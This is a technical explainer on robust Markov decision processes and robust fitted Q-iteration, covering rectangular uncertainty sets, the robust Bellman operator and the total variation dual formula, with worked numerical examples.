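# Robust Markov decision processes under changed dynamics, and how dual formulations alter fitted Q-iteration

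## Markov decision processes, fitted Q-iteration and changed dynamics

A robust Markov decision process models decisions made over time when nobody knows exactly how a system will respond to an action. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well under the worst response within a bounded set of possibilities. The subject lies between operations research and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from experience, and has been an active field since the mid-2000s. Some recent work aims to learn robust policies from recorded data. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI), a standard method for learning policies from recorded data, repeats an ordinary regression many times over one dataset. It produces a policy for the system that generated the data. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022)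 proposed a robust variant, RFQI, for learning a policy to use on a system that differs from the one that generated the data.

### States, actions and values

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that is in some state s at each time step. A decision-maker picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

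*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager observes whether a bus engine has low or high mileage and decides whether to keep or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine moves to high mileage with probability 0.5. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and always returns it to low mileage. The discount factor is 0.9.

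A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onward. Its Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. The best policy for the engine is to keep at low mileage and replace at high, and two equations fix its values:

V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(low) + 0.5 × V(high))

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low)

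The solution is 5.3448 at low mileage and 4.3103 at high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine for one more period and following the policy after that is worth 4.0793. Replacement is therefore better by 0.2310, even though it loses money immediately.

Those equations took the best policy as given. The Bellman operator T makes it possible to find that policy. It turns any guess Q at the Q-function into a new guess:

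(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q(s',a')

The sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. The new guess is the reward now plus the discounted average, over next states, of the best value that the old guess assigns there. Value iteration applies T repeatedly. If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the first sweep gives the engine's two states the values 1 and 0.2. Only immediate rewards count so far, and keeping the engine looks best in both states. The second sweep gives 1.54 and 0.40, and replacing the engine now looks better than keeping it at high mileage, by 0.40 to 0.38.

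Value iteration converges because T is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after T is applied to both. Taking a maximum or a probability-weighted average cannot widen the largest difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives from this that T leaves exactly one function unchanged, that the error after t sweeps is at most γ^t times the initial error, and that picking the action with the highest value in each state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state. For the engine, fifty sweeps starting from zero bring the error below 0.03. The number of sweeps grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ), so tasks where distant rewards matter more take longer to solve.

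### Fitted Q-iteration

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state and action, requirements that practical problems seldom meet. According to Grand-Clément, one sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, for |S| states and |A| actions. If a robot's state is described by ten numbers, each divided into ten bins, there are ten billion possible states, and a million recorded transitions would leave nearly the whole table empty.

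Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) replaces the table of Q-values with a regression and the transition probabilities with data. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel named the algorithm in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005), though Ernst and colleagues had described it in an earlier paper. The idea of fitting value iteration to data goes back to Gordon in the 1990s.

1. Collect a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s'). They may come from one long run or from many short ones. The probabilities that generated the next states make up the nominal model, written P°.
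2. Choose a function class, the family of functions from which the regression will pick: regression trees, linear combinations of features, neural networks. Set the first function Q₀ to zero everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition, compute the target r + γ max Q(s',a') with the current function Q.
4. Regress the targets on the pairs (s,a), usually by least squares. The fitted function is the new Q.
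5. Go back to step 3. After the last round, the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The regression inputs stay the same in every round, and only the targets change. In the first round the targets are just the rewards, so the first fitted function estimates the return over one step, and the N-th estimates it over N steps. The fit also gives values for state-action pairs that never occurred in the data, and these values may be accurate or inaccurate.

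The regression also averages over next states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state-action pair has reward 1. Under the nominal model, it leads to one of three next states, whose best Q-values are 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected next value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8, so the Bellman operator returns 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12. A single recorded transition gives a target of 10, 6.4 or 1, depending on the next state. Least squares pulls the fitted value towards the mean of these targets, which is also 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.12. FQI can therefore do without the transition probabilities, but only because the average it needs is under the distribution that produced the data.

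A bound from Ernst and colleagues can help in choosing the number of rounds. The loss from stopping after N rounds is at most 2γ^N B/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds. It leaves out regression error, and applied work often stops much earlier. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on heart and lung support, uses ten rounds after an initial fit to the rewards, with a separate set of boosted regression trees for each action.

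Value iteration is guaranteed to converge, but FQI is not always. Ernst and colleagues prove that FQI converges when the regression's output is a weighted average of the targets, with weights that do not depend on the targets, as in nearest-neighbour methods. One of their tree methods does not meet this condition but consistently outperformed the one that does, so the guarantee is a poor guide to accuracy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) restates a 1996 result showing that FQI, when used to evaluate a fixed policy, can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function. This can happen because each round needs a good fit to the Bellman operator's output for the current function, and that output may lie outside the class even when the true Q-function lies inside it.

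The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Unlike most assumptions about regression, this one can become less true as the class grows. Analyses also assume coverage, meaning that the dataset represents well enough the states and actions that the policies under study would reach. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) extends the standard analysis to the case where actions are continuous and the data-collecting policy changes during collection.

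### When the dynamics change

More data and a better function class bring FQI closer to the best policy for P°, but they do not correct for differences between P° and the system on which the policy will run.

Such differences are common. Simulators contain modelling errors from the start. Panaganti and colleagues mention a mobile robot whose sensor noise, action delay, friction and mass differ from the simulator's settings, and which then encounters terrain, weather and obstacles that were not in its training. Systems also drift after training. Bearings wear, a robot arm picks up a heavier payload, or an actuator loses part of its force. In an MDP, these differences mean that the same action in the same state leads to next states with different probabilities. Sensor noise fits this description less well because it affects the reading of the state, not the physical transitions. Delay also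 fits poorly unless the state includes commands that have been sent but not yet carried out.

The harm a change does depends on the task. Suppose the low-mileage engine wears out faster, so that its probability of moving to high mileage rises from 0.5 to 1. The value at low mileage drops from 5.34 to 2.89, but the old policy remains optimal, as it does for every probability in between.

In an example from Grand-Clément, by contrast, one action leads from the starting state to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The best action changes from the second to the first as p rises above 1/2. With γ = 0.9, training at p = 0.55 favours the first action. If the real system has p = 0.45, always choosing that action is worth 2.13, compared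 with 2.61 for the second. The policy is wrong, but the loss is limited because the two actions have nearly equal value when p is near 1/2.

A small change in dynamics usually needs many steps to cause a large loss. For example, a robot might choose between a fast route earning 1 per step and a slow route earning 0.8, where a fall ends all further reward. With γ = 0.99 and no risk of falling, the fast route is worth 100 and the slow one 80. If worn feet add a 1% chance of a fall at each step of the fast route, its value drops to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, while the slow route is still worth 80. The policy that was optimal in training now earns less than two thirds of what the alternative would. Such failures matter in practice. Panaganti and colleagues, citing earlier work in robotics, write that learned policies can fail dramatically under even mild changes.

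The standard target does not reflect this exposure. An action that always leads to a state worth 6.8 has a target of 7.12, the same as the gamble between 10, 6 and 0. If wear shifted some probability from 10 to 0, only the gamble would lose value, but FQI ranks the two actions equally. Robust methods distinguish them by replacing the average under P° with the lowest average over an uncertainty set, a bounded set of models around P°.

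### Proofs, simulators and real systems

That replacement may reduce reward on the nominal model, since the policy must also guard against bad models. Evidence on whether the protection is worth the lost reward can come from proofs, simulators, recorded data or hardware trials. For RFQI, Panaganti and colleagues provide a proof and simulator tests.

A theorem can cover every model in an uncertainty set, including those nobody would think to test, and can establish how many records are enough. But it holds only under its assumptions. It is hard to verify completeness for a neural network or coverage for a given dataset, and a real change in dynamics may fall outside the set. Rawat adds that theory in reinforcement learning trails experiment, often by years, so a method may work well before anyone can prove why, and the lack of a proof is only weak evidence against it.

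In a simulator, researchers can train a policy at one value of friction or mass, test it at many others while holding everything else fixed, and repeat the experiment with new random seeds. This is the most direct way to see whether a robust policy loses less performance than a standard one as the dynamics move away from P°. But the experimenters choose which parameters to vary and how far, and the simulator is itself a simplification. Rawat describes the experiments as brittle and the benchmarks as stylised, and notes that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges. A gain in one simulator with one codebase is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be.

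Recorded data capture the peculiarities of a real system, including ones that are hard to simulate, such as how patients respond to treatment. But it is difficult to score a new policy on decisions that an old policy made. The direct method reweights each recorded run by how likely the new policy was to produce it, and Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data this needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the old policy chose between two actions at random, the weight on a run of twenty decisions can reach 2²⁰, about a million. Estimates that use a value function avoid this growth, but they again depend on completeness and coverage. Records also reflect the dynamics at the time of recording, so testing a policy against changed dynamics requires data from a second site or a later period, or the machine itself.

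Hardware trials expose a policy to the actual mismatch, with friction, delay, wear and payload all present together, so they come closest to the situation robust methods are meant for. They are also slow and expensive, so experimenters tend to do few runs. Unless they change one thing at a time, it is hard to trace a success or failure to a particular cause.

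## Value targets from the worst model in a bounded set

The models in the uncertainty set 𝒫 share the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. The usual set contains every model within a radius ρ of P°. When ρ = 0, the set contains only P° and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

Distance can be measured in several ways. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Other common choices are the largest difference in any single probability and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The radius can also vary, and Grand-Clément suggests adjusting it to the number of times each transition occurs in the data. A set can also come from a simulator. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*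 (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an inventory problem in which the plausible models correspond to low, normal and peak rates of customer demand.

Write V^{π,P}(s) for the value of policy π from state s under model P. The robust value of π is its value under the worst model in the set:

V_rob^π(s) = min over P in 𝒫 of V^{π,P}(s)

The objective is to find the policy for which this minimum is largest:

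max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V^{π,P}(s)

The problem resembles a game in which an adversary sees the policy and then picks the allowed model that gives it the lowest value. The real system need not be adversarial for the policy to earn at least its robust value on average, as long as that system lies in the set. If a set built from data contains the true model with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

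So far, the minimum is taken over whole models. For a system with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a model has 10,000 probability distributions, and changing the distribution for one state and action can change the value of every state that leads there. Ordinary dynamic programming avoids a similar problem with policies by choosing the action in each state separately. Robust dynamic programming needs to be able to choose the worst-case distributions separately too.

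### Rectangularity

Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui, laid the foundations for solving robust MDPs this way. The idea is older: according to Grand-Clément, the first paper on robust MDPs, from 1973, already used the kind of uncertainty set that the 2005 papers studied. The assumption behind it is now known as rectangularity, after the rectangle, in which any allowed x can go with any allowed y. It has two main forms:

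- A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it consists of a separate set 𝒫_sa of next-state distributions for each state and action, and every combination of choices from these sets is an allowed model.
- A set is s-rectangular if the choices are separate for each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two of its models, copying the distributions for some states from one and for the remaining states from the other always produces a model in the set. A set built by varying one friction coefficient for a whole floor is not s-rectangular, because mixing two models would make the floor slippery in some places and rough in others.

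For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions in each state are next-state distributions from the allowed set, and it aims to minimize the policy's return. Choosing distributions for every state gives the adversary a complete policy. Under rectangularity, those choices also form a model in 𝒫, so the adversary's best policy is the worst model. By the standard theory of MDPs, a single model is therefore worst from every starting state and can be found state by state.

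### The robust Bellman operator

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the minimisation over whole models therefore splits into one small minimisation for each state and action. The robust Bellman operator T_rob uses it to update a guess Q:

(T_rob Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min Σ p(s') max Q(s',a')

The minimum is over distributions p in 𝒫_sa, the sum is over next states s', and the maximum is over next actions a'. The minimisation is called the inner problem. Apart from it, the formula is the ordinary Bellman operator.

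The robust operator is also a contraction with the same factor γ. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most d everywhere. Their maxima over actions, V₁ and V₂, then differ by at most d in every state. Let p₂ be the distribution in 𝒫_sa that gives V₂ its lowest average. Then

min Σ p(s')V₁(s') ≤ Σ p₂(s')V₁(s') ≤ Σ p₂(s')V₂(s') + d = min Σ p(s')V₂(s') + d

The first inequality holds because a minimum cannot exceed the value at any particular choice. The second holds because an average of V₁ exceeds the same average of V₂ by at most d. Multiplying by γ and adding the reward shows that T_rob Q₁ exceeds T_rob Q₂ by at most γd. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the bound in the other direction.

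T_rob therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it at the same rate as ordinary value iteration. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a bound for the ordinary operator under which, with γ = 0.9, reducing an error of 10 to 0.01 takes at most about 70 sweeps. A robust sweep takes more computation, however, because it includes solving an inner problem for every state and action.

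For the bus engine from the previous section, let the next-state distribution for each state and action shift by up to 0.2 in total variation. In the worst model, a low-mileage engine moves to high mileage with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and one replacement in five fails to return the engine to low mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine already leads to the worse state, so that distribution does not change. The robust values are 3.48 at low mileage and 2.45 at high mileage, down from 5.34 and 4.31. Replacing is still the best choice at high mileage, but its advantage over keeping the engine for one more period shrinks from 0.23 to 0.04.

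The contraction argument assumes exact updates. Li and colleagues point out that it can fail when a function class approximates the values, because T_rob shrinks the largest difference between two functions, whereas a least-squares fit controls the average squared difference. Like ordinary FQI, repeated robust evaluation of a fixed policy can then diverge even with linear functions, unless the class is Bellman complete for the robust update. One known condition that prevents divergence is that every model in the set gives each transition less than 1/γ times its nominal probability. At γ = 0.99, this allows an increase of only about 1%, far too little for most changes that robust methods are meant to handle.

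### Solving the example directly

In the earlier FQI example, next states worth 10, 6 and 0 had nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave an expected next value of 6.8 and a target of 7.12. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution within total variation distance 0.2 of these probabilities, and no state in the MDP is worth less than 0.

The adversary may move at most 0.2 of probability. Moving it from the state worth 6 to the state worth 0 lowers the average by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Moving it from 10 to 6 lowers the average by 0.8. Moving it from 10 to 0 lowers the average by 2, and no other move does more damage. The worst distribution is therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and its expected next value is

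0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8

The robust target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32.

The same procedure works for any radius. It moves probability to the worst next state, first from the best state and then, once that has none left, from the second best. At radius 0.5, the state worth 10 has no probability left and the target is 2.62. At radius 0.8 and above, all the probability is on the worst state, so the target is the reward of 1.

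The robust target also separates this gamble from the action that always leads to a state worth 6.8, which FQI ranked equally. If the set allows that safer action to lead to the state worth 0 as well, its worst expected value is 0.8 × 6.8 = 5.44 and its robust target is 5.90. It ranks above the gamble, although its target has also fallen. If the set allows only next states that are possible under P°, the safer action still always leads to the state worth 6.8 and keeps its target of 7.12. The choice of set therefore affects both the ranking and the size of the targets.

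Solving the problem this way requires the nominal probabilities and the value of the worst reachable state, neither of which is directly available from a dataset. Averaging the recorded targets, as FQI does, would give 7.12 for any radius. The dual form of the inner problem also gives 5.32, by optimising over a single number using averages under P°.

### When a simple policy is enough

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it never randomises). Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with showing that this remains true for (s,a)-rectangular sets. It remains true because the inner problem gives each action a single worst-case value, and mixing two actions gives a weighted average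 of their values, which cannot exceed the larger one. The best policy therefore takes the action with the largest value. Grand-Clément proves the result for any compact set (one that is bounded and contains its boundary) and shows that the same policy is optimal from every starting state. Methods based on Q-functions depend on this property because they pick a single action by comparing Q-values.

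With s-rectangular sets, randomising can help. In the earlier example, the first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If p can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the same action guarantees a value of 1.89. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees 2.37, because lowering one action's probability of reaching the good state raises the other's, so the coin toss reaches it half the time whatever p is. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular with the same range for each action, both probabilities could be 0.4 at once, and the coin toss would guarantee only 1.89.

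An s-rectangular set must also be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its models, to guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal. Suppose p can only be 0 or 1. A policy can then toss a coin on the first visit, see where the chosen action leads, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. Grand-Clément shows that remembering the past helps in this case. The adaptive policy guarantees 4.29 at γ = 0.9, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. If the set includes all the values between 0 and 1, one observation no longer reveals p, and tossing a coin on every visit is optimal again.

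### What fails without rectangularity

The contraction proof compares averages in a single state, so T_rob has a fixed point even if the set is not rectangular. But the fixed point may no longer be the robust value of anything. A counterexample from the notes by Grand-Clément has two decision states, A and B, that share one unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts, and rewards depend on the next state. The average rewards are:

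| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − p | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2p − 1 |

Dynamic programming treats the two states separately. In A, the first action is better for every p and is worth 0 in its worst case, at p = 1. In B, the second action is worth −1 in its worst case, at p = 0, so the first action, worth 0, is better. Dynamic programming therefore gives a robust value of 0 if the process starts in A or B with equal probability.

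That figure assumes p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, which no model in the set allows. A policy can exploit this by taking the first action in A and tossing a fair coin in B. Its average reward is

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼

for every value of p. The policy recommended by dynamic programming guarantees only 0, because p may equal 1. Yet the coin toss is a bad choice if the process is certain to start in B, where it could lose ½ on average. So the best action in B depends on how likely it was that the process would start in A, and no policy is best for every starting distribution.

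Memory can also help. In another example from Grand-Clément, the next state always comes from the same unknown distribution over two states, whatever the current state and action. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that adapts its later choices to the first transition guarantees −2.66, because that transition gives information about the distribution that generates all the others.

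Computation also becomes harder. Even finding the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof that Grand-Clément adapts from earlier work uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. The nodes become states, there is only one action, and each visit to the start gives a reward of 1. The models may use only the links in the network, and the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. Transition probabilities therefore can't be chosen independently for each state, so the set is not rectangular. The constraints also imply that the average time to return to the start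 cannot exceed the number of nodes, n. The worst model has as few visits to the start as possible, and its value can be as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. A fast method for evaluating the policy would therefore also solve the cycle problem quickly.

### Does rectangularity make policies too cautious?

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by allowing the worst case to be chosen separately for each state. In most physical systems, the resulting combination of worst cases is implausible. A robot's payload has the same mass in every state, for example, but a rectangular set can include a model in which the payload is heavy whenever the robot accelerates and light whenever it needs grip. A policy may earn less reward because it is optimized for models that could never occur.

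In the bus engine example, raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.25 changes the best robust policy from replacing a high-mileage engine to keeping it forever. Keeping it is worth 2 under every model in which a high-mileage engine stays at high mileage. Replacing it is worth slightly less, 1.98, when low-mileage engines wear out with probability 0.75 and one replacement in four fails. But replacing it is worth 3.06 if only the wear is faster and 3.27 if only the replacements fail, so a planner who thought that the two faults would not occur together should still replace high-mileage engines. If P° is correct, the robust policy for radius 0.25 earns 2 from high mileage, while the ordinary policy earns 4.31.

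The objection is serious, but dropping rectangularity altogether is not an attractive remedy. Grand-Clément proves that for compact convex sets, dynamic programming gives the correct robust value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular. Li and colleagues cite a related result that if the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every policy, there is an equivalent problem with an s-rectangular set. An update of this kind that works in general therefore already uses a rectangular set, explicitly or implicitly.

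A rectangular set also gives a valid guarantee when the real uncertainty is not rectangular, provided that it contains all the plausible models. Adding models to a set cannot raise the minimum value over it, so the value computed from the larger set is a lower bound for the smaller one. In the example with A and B, dynamic programming gave 0 where ¼ was achievable, which is too low but still a valid lower bound.

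Independence between states is sometimes realistic. When the models are estimated from data, the estimate for each state and action comes from its own records, so its error is largely unrelated to the errors elsewhere, although they are unlikely to all be as bad as possible at once. The dynamics may also change during operation, as they do with gusts of wind or a worsening fault. For compact convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that letting the adversary pick a new model at each time step does not lower the best achievable worst-case value, so the guarantee also covers drift within the set. A set that assumes one fixed but unknown friction coefficient would not give a guarantee against such drift.

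Some sets also reduce the caution while still allowing dynamic programming. The s-rectangular sets that Ho and colleagues study give each state a total budget for deviations, shared among its actions, so not every action can deviate by the full amount at once. They report that this typically improves the resulting policy, for instance when the set comes from data, though the policy may have to randomise. Li and colleagues instead limit the models in each state to mixtures of a few that a simulator can produce, such as those for the three demand rates. The mixture may still differ between states. A total variation ball, by contrast, includes shifts of probability that no physical parameter would cause.

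Some robust problems with non-rectangular sets can still be solved under extra conditions. Grand-Clément discusses three classes of such sets. One class, k-rectangular sets, allows limited dependence between the probabilities in different states. Another, r-rectangular sets (or factor models), assumes that every next-state distribution is a mixture of a few common distributions, called factors. The mixture weights are known, and only the factors are uncertain. Because many states share the same factors, their probabilities change together.

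Factor models are solvable if the reward does not depend on the next state, because each transition can be split into two steps, first drawing a factor according to the known proportions and then drawing the next state from that factor. Treating each factor as an extra state with its own uncertain distribution, and adjusting the discounting for the additional steps, gives an enlarged problem that is (s,a)-rectangular. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

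Factor models answer the objection less fully than they might seem to. When rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst version of a factor puts the most weight on low-value states, and it is the same for every state and action that uses the factor, so the adversary loses nothing by having to choose it once for all of them. Grand-Clément accordingly finds that a factor model has the same Bellman operator as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. Any reduction in caution must come from that set being smaller than a ball around P°, not from the links between states.

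## Dual forms of the worst-case expectation

We cannot repeat the direct calculation for the gamble between 10, 6 and 0 with a dataset alone, because all the records come from P° and none from the worst model. Panaganti and colleagues point out that generating data from every model in the uncertainty set is infeasible.

One way around this is to reweight the records. In the example, the worst distribution gives the state worth 10 a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so each record that ends there would count 0.6 times. Each record that ends in the state worth 0 would count twice. The weighted average is then the correct value, 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 × 0 = 4.8. But computing the weights requires P°, which can be estimated by counting only in small tabular problems. Large weights on rare next states also make the estimate noisy, and reweighting cannot account for next states that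 never occur in the data.

The dual form replaces the search over distributions with a search over one or two numbers, and it takes averages only under P°. Below, E[·] denotes an average under P°, and V(s') = max Q(s',a') is the best Q-value in the next state.

### The general dual

Many common distances are f-divergences. Let t(s') = p(s')/P°(s') be the ratio of a next state's probability under another model to its nominal probability. An f-divergence is the average E[f(t)] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) to |t − 1|/2 gives total variation distance, t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

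The inner problem is then to choose ratios t ≥ 0 that make E[tV] as small as possible, subject to E[t] = 1 (probabilities add up to 1) and E[f(t)] ≤ ρ (the model lies in the set). The standard technique puts a price on each constraint: λ > 0 for divergence and η for total probability. This gives the expression

E[tV] + λ(E[f(t)] − ρ) + η(1 − E[t])

For ratios that satisfy both constraints, the expression is never larger than E[tV]. Its minimum over all ratios t ≥ 0, with the constraints dropped, is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. That minimum is easy to find because each next state has its own ratio. It involves the convex conjugate of f,

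f*(u) = max over t ≥ 0 of ut − f(t)

and the lower bound is

η − λρ − λE[f*((η − V)/λ)]

Every λ and η gives a lower bound, and the largest of these bounds equals the worst-case expectation. This equality, called strong duality, holds because the problem is convex and P° strictly satisfies the divergence constraint whenever ρ > 0.

### The total variation case

For f(t) = |t − 1|/2, the quantity ut − f(t) is a line with a kink at t = 1. Its slope is u + ½ before the kink and u − ½ after it, which leaves three cases:

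- If u is above ½, the line keeps rising and f*(u) is infinite.
- If u is between −½ and ½, the peak is at t = 1 and f*(u) = u.
- If u is below −½, the peak is at t = 0 and f*(u) = −½.

So f*(u) is the larger of u and −½, as long as u does not exceed ½. An infinite value would make the bound useless, so (η − V)/λ must be at most ½ for every next state. Under that condition, the bound becomes

η − λρ − E[max(η − V, −λ/2)]

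Write (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0. Since max(x, −λ/2) = (x + λ/2)₊ − λ/2, renaming η + λ/2 as η turns the bound into

η − λρ − E[(η − V)₊]

and the condition into λ ≥ η − min V. The multiplier λ now appears only in the term −λρ, so the smallest permitted λ is best, namely (η − min V)₊. One number is left to optimise:

worst case = max over η of η − E[(η − V)₊] − ρ(η − min V)₊

The states that min V ranges over depend on which models are allowed. The derivation used ratios to P°, so it covers only models that give no probability to next states that P° rules out. For those models, the minimum is over the next states possible under P°. The full total variation ball also includes models that put probability on other states. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that the same formula holds for the full ball if the minimum runs over all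 states. The minimum must include the states that P° rules out because probability placed on them also adds to the distance, at half a unit per unit of probability. Unless the condition on λ holds for those states too, the expression can fall without limit.

For the earlier action that always leads to a state worth 6.8, the formula gives 6.8 when the minimum is taken over reachable states and 5.44 when it is taken over all states. Both values match the direct calculation.

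### A quantile and a tail mean

If the lowest value anywhere is zero, the formula shortens to

worst case = max over η ≥ 0 of (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V)₊]

For the gamble between 10, 6 and 0 with ρ = 0.2, η = 10 gives

0.8 × 10 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) = 8 − 3.2 = 4.8

This matches the direct calculation, so the target is again 5.32. Other choices of η give lower values: 3.6 at η = 6, 4.2 at η = 8 and 4.4 at η = 12.

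The best η is a (1 − ρ)-quantile of the next-state value V. As η increases, (1 − ρ)η grows at the rate 1 − ρ, and E[(η − V)₊] grows at a rate equal to the probability that V is below η. These rates are equal where that probability reaches 1 − ρ. In the example, half of the outcomes are worth 6 or less and all are worth 10 or less, so the 0.8-quantile is 10.

At this η, the formula sums the probability-weighted values of the worst 1 − ρ share of outcomes, so the worst case is 1 − ρ times the mean of that share. Here, the worst 80% consists of probability 0.2 at zero, 0.3 at six and 0.3 at ten. Its mean is 4.8/0.8 = 6, which gives a worst case of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The adversary has replaced the best 20% of outcomes with the worst state, which contributes nothing. In finance, the same tail mean is a measure of risk called conditional value at risk.

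At ρ = 0.5, any η from 6 to 10 is a 0.5-quantile, and all of them give 1.8 and the earlier target of 2.62, so the best η need not be unique even though the worst case is. The quantile never exceeds the largest next-state value, which is at most 100 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99. Panaganti and colleagues let η range up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), which is 1,000 for the same γ and ρ = 0.2. This range is valid but wider than necessary.

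Every η gives a lower bound, so if the averages are exact, a poorly chosen η can only make the worst case look worse than it is. In the example, the bound drops by 0.3 for each unit that η is below 10 (down to 6) and by 0.2 for each unit above 10.

For a fixed η, the formula is also a plain average, so each recorded transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. With η = 10, next states worth 10, 6 and 0 contribute 8, 4 and −2, giving targets of 8.2, 4.6 and −0.8. The mean of these targets under P° is 5.32, so least squares can average them as in ordinary FQI.

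This works only if η is the same for all transitions from a given state and action. If an algorithm chose the best η for each transition using the next state s', it would always choose η = V(s'). The estimates would be 8, 4.8 and 0, and their mean of 5.44 would be too high. The dual network in RFQI therefore takes only the state and action as inputs.

### The lowest value

Finding the lowest value is easy in a small table but infeasible with a neural network over a large state space. Panaganti and colleagues avoid the search by assuming a fail-state, an absorbing state with zero reward under every model, such as a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. If no reward is negative, the lowest value is then zero. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* makes the weaker assumption that the lowest robust value is zero, whichever state has it. *Distributionally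 Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) uses both kinds of assumption for teams of agents.

A wrong lowest value changes the robust values but often leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the lowest robust value is m and the algorithm uses 0. Every update for every state and action then omits the same amount, γρm, so all the Q-values are too low by γρm/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) and the order of the actions stays the same. For the bus engine with ρ = 0.2, the lowest robust value is 2.45. Using 0 lowers the two robust values from 3.48 and 2.45 to 1.91 and 0.87, but replacing a high-mileage engine is still better than keeping it, by 0.04.

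The argument holds only if updates are exact and the uncertainty set allows every state-action pair to lead to the same lowest-value state. It also fails if some values are fixed rather than computed by the update. For example, if a program assigns zero to the end of an episode but earlier states can have negative values, zero is not the lowest value and the error no longer shifts all values equally.

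### A smaller discount factor

Suppose an action has a single certain successor s'. All the outcomes are then worth V(s'), so the mean of any share of them is V(s') too. With a lowest value of zero, the total variation target is

r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s')

This is the ordinary target with γ(1 − ρ) in place of the discount factor γ, so if every transition is deterministic, the robust problem is an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, the discount factor falls to 0.792, and the discounted sum of a constant reward of 1 falls from 100 to about 4.8. This equivalence matters for experiments in simulators whose transitions are nearly deterministic.

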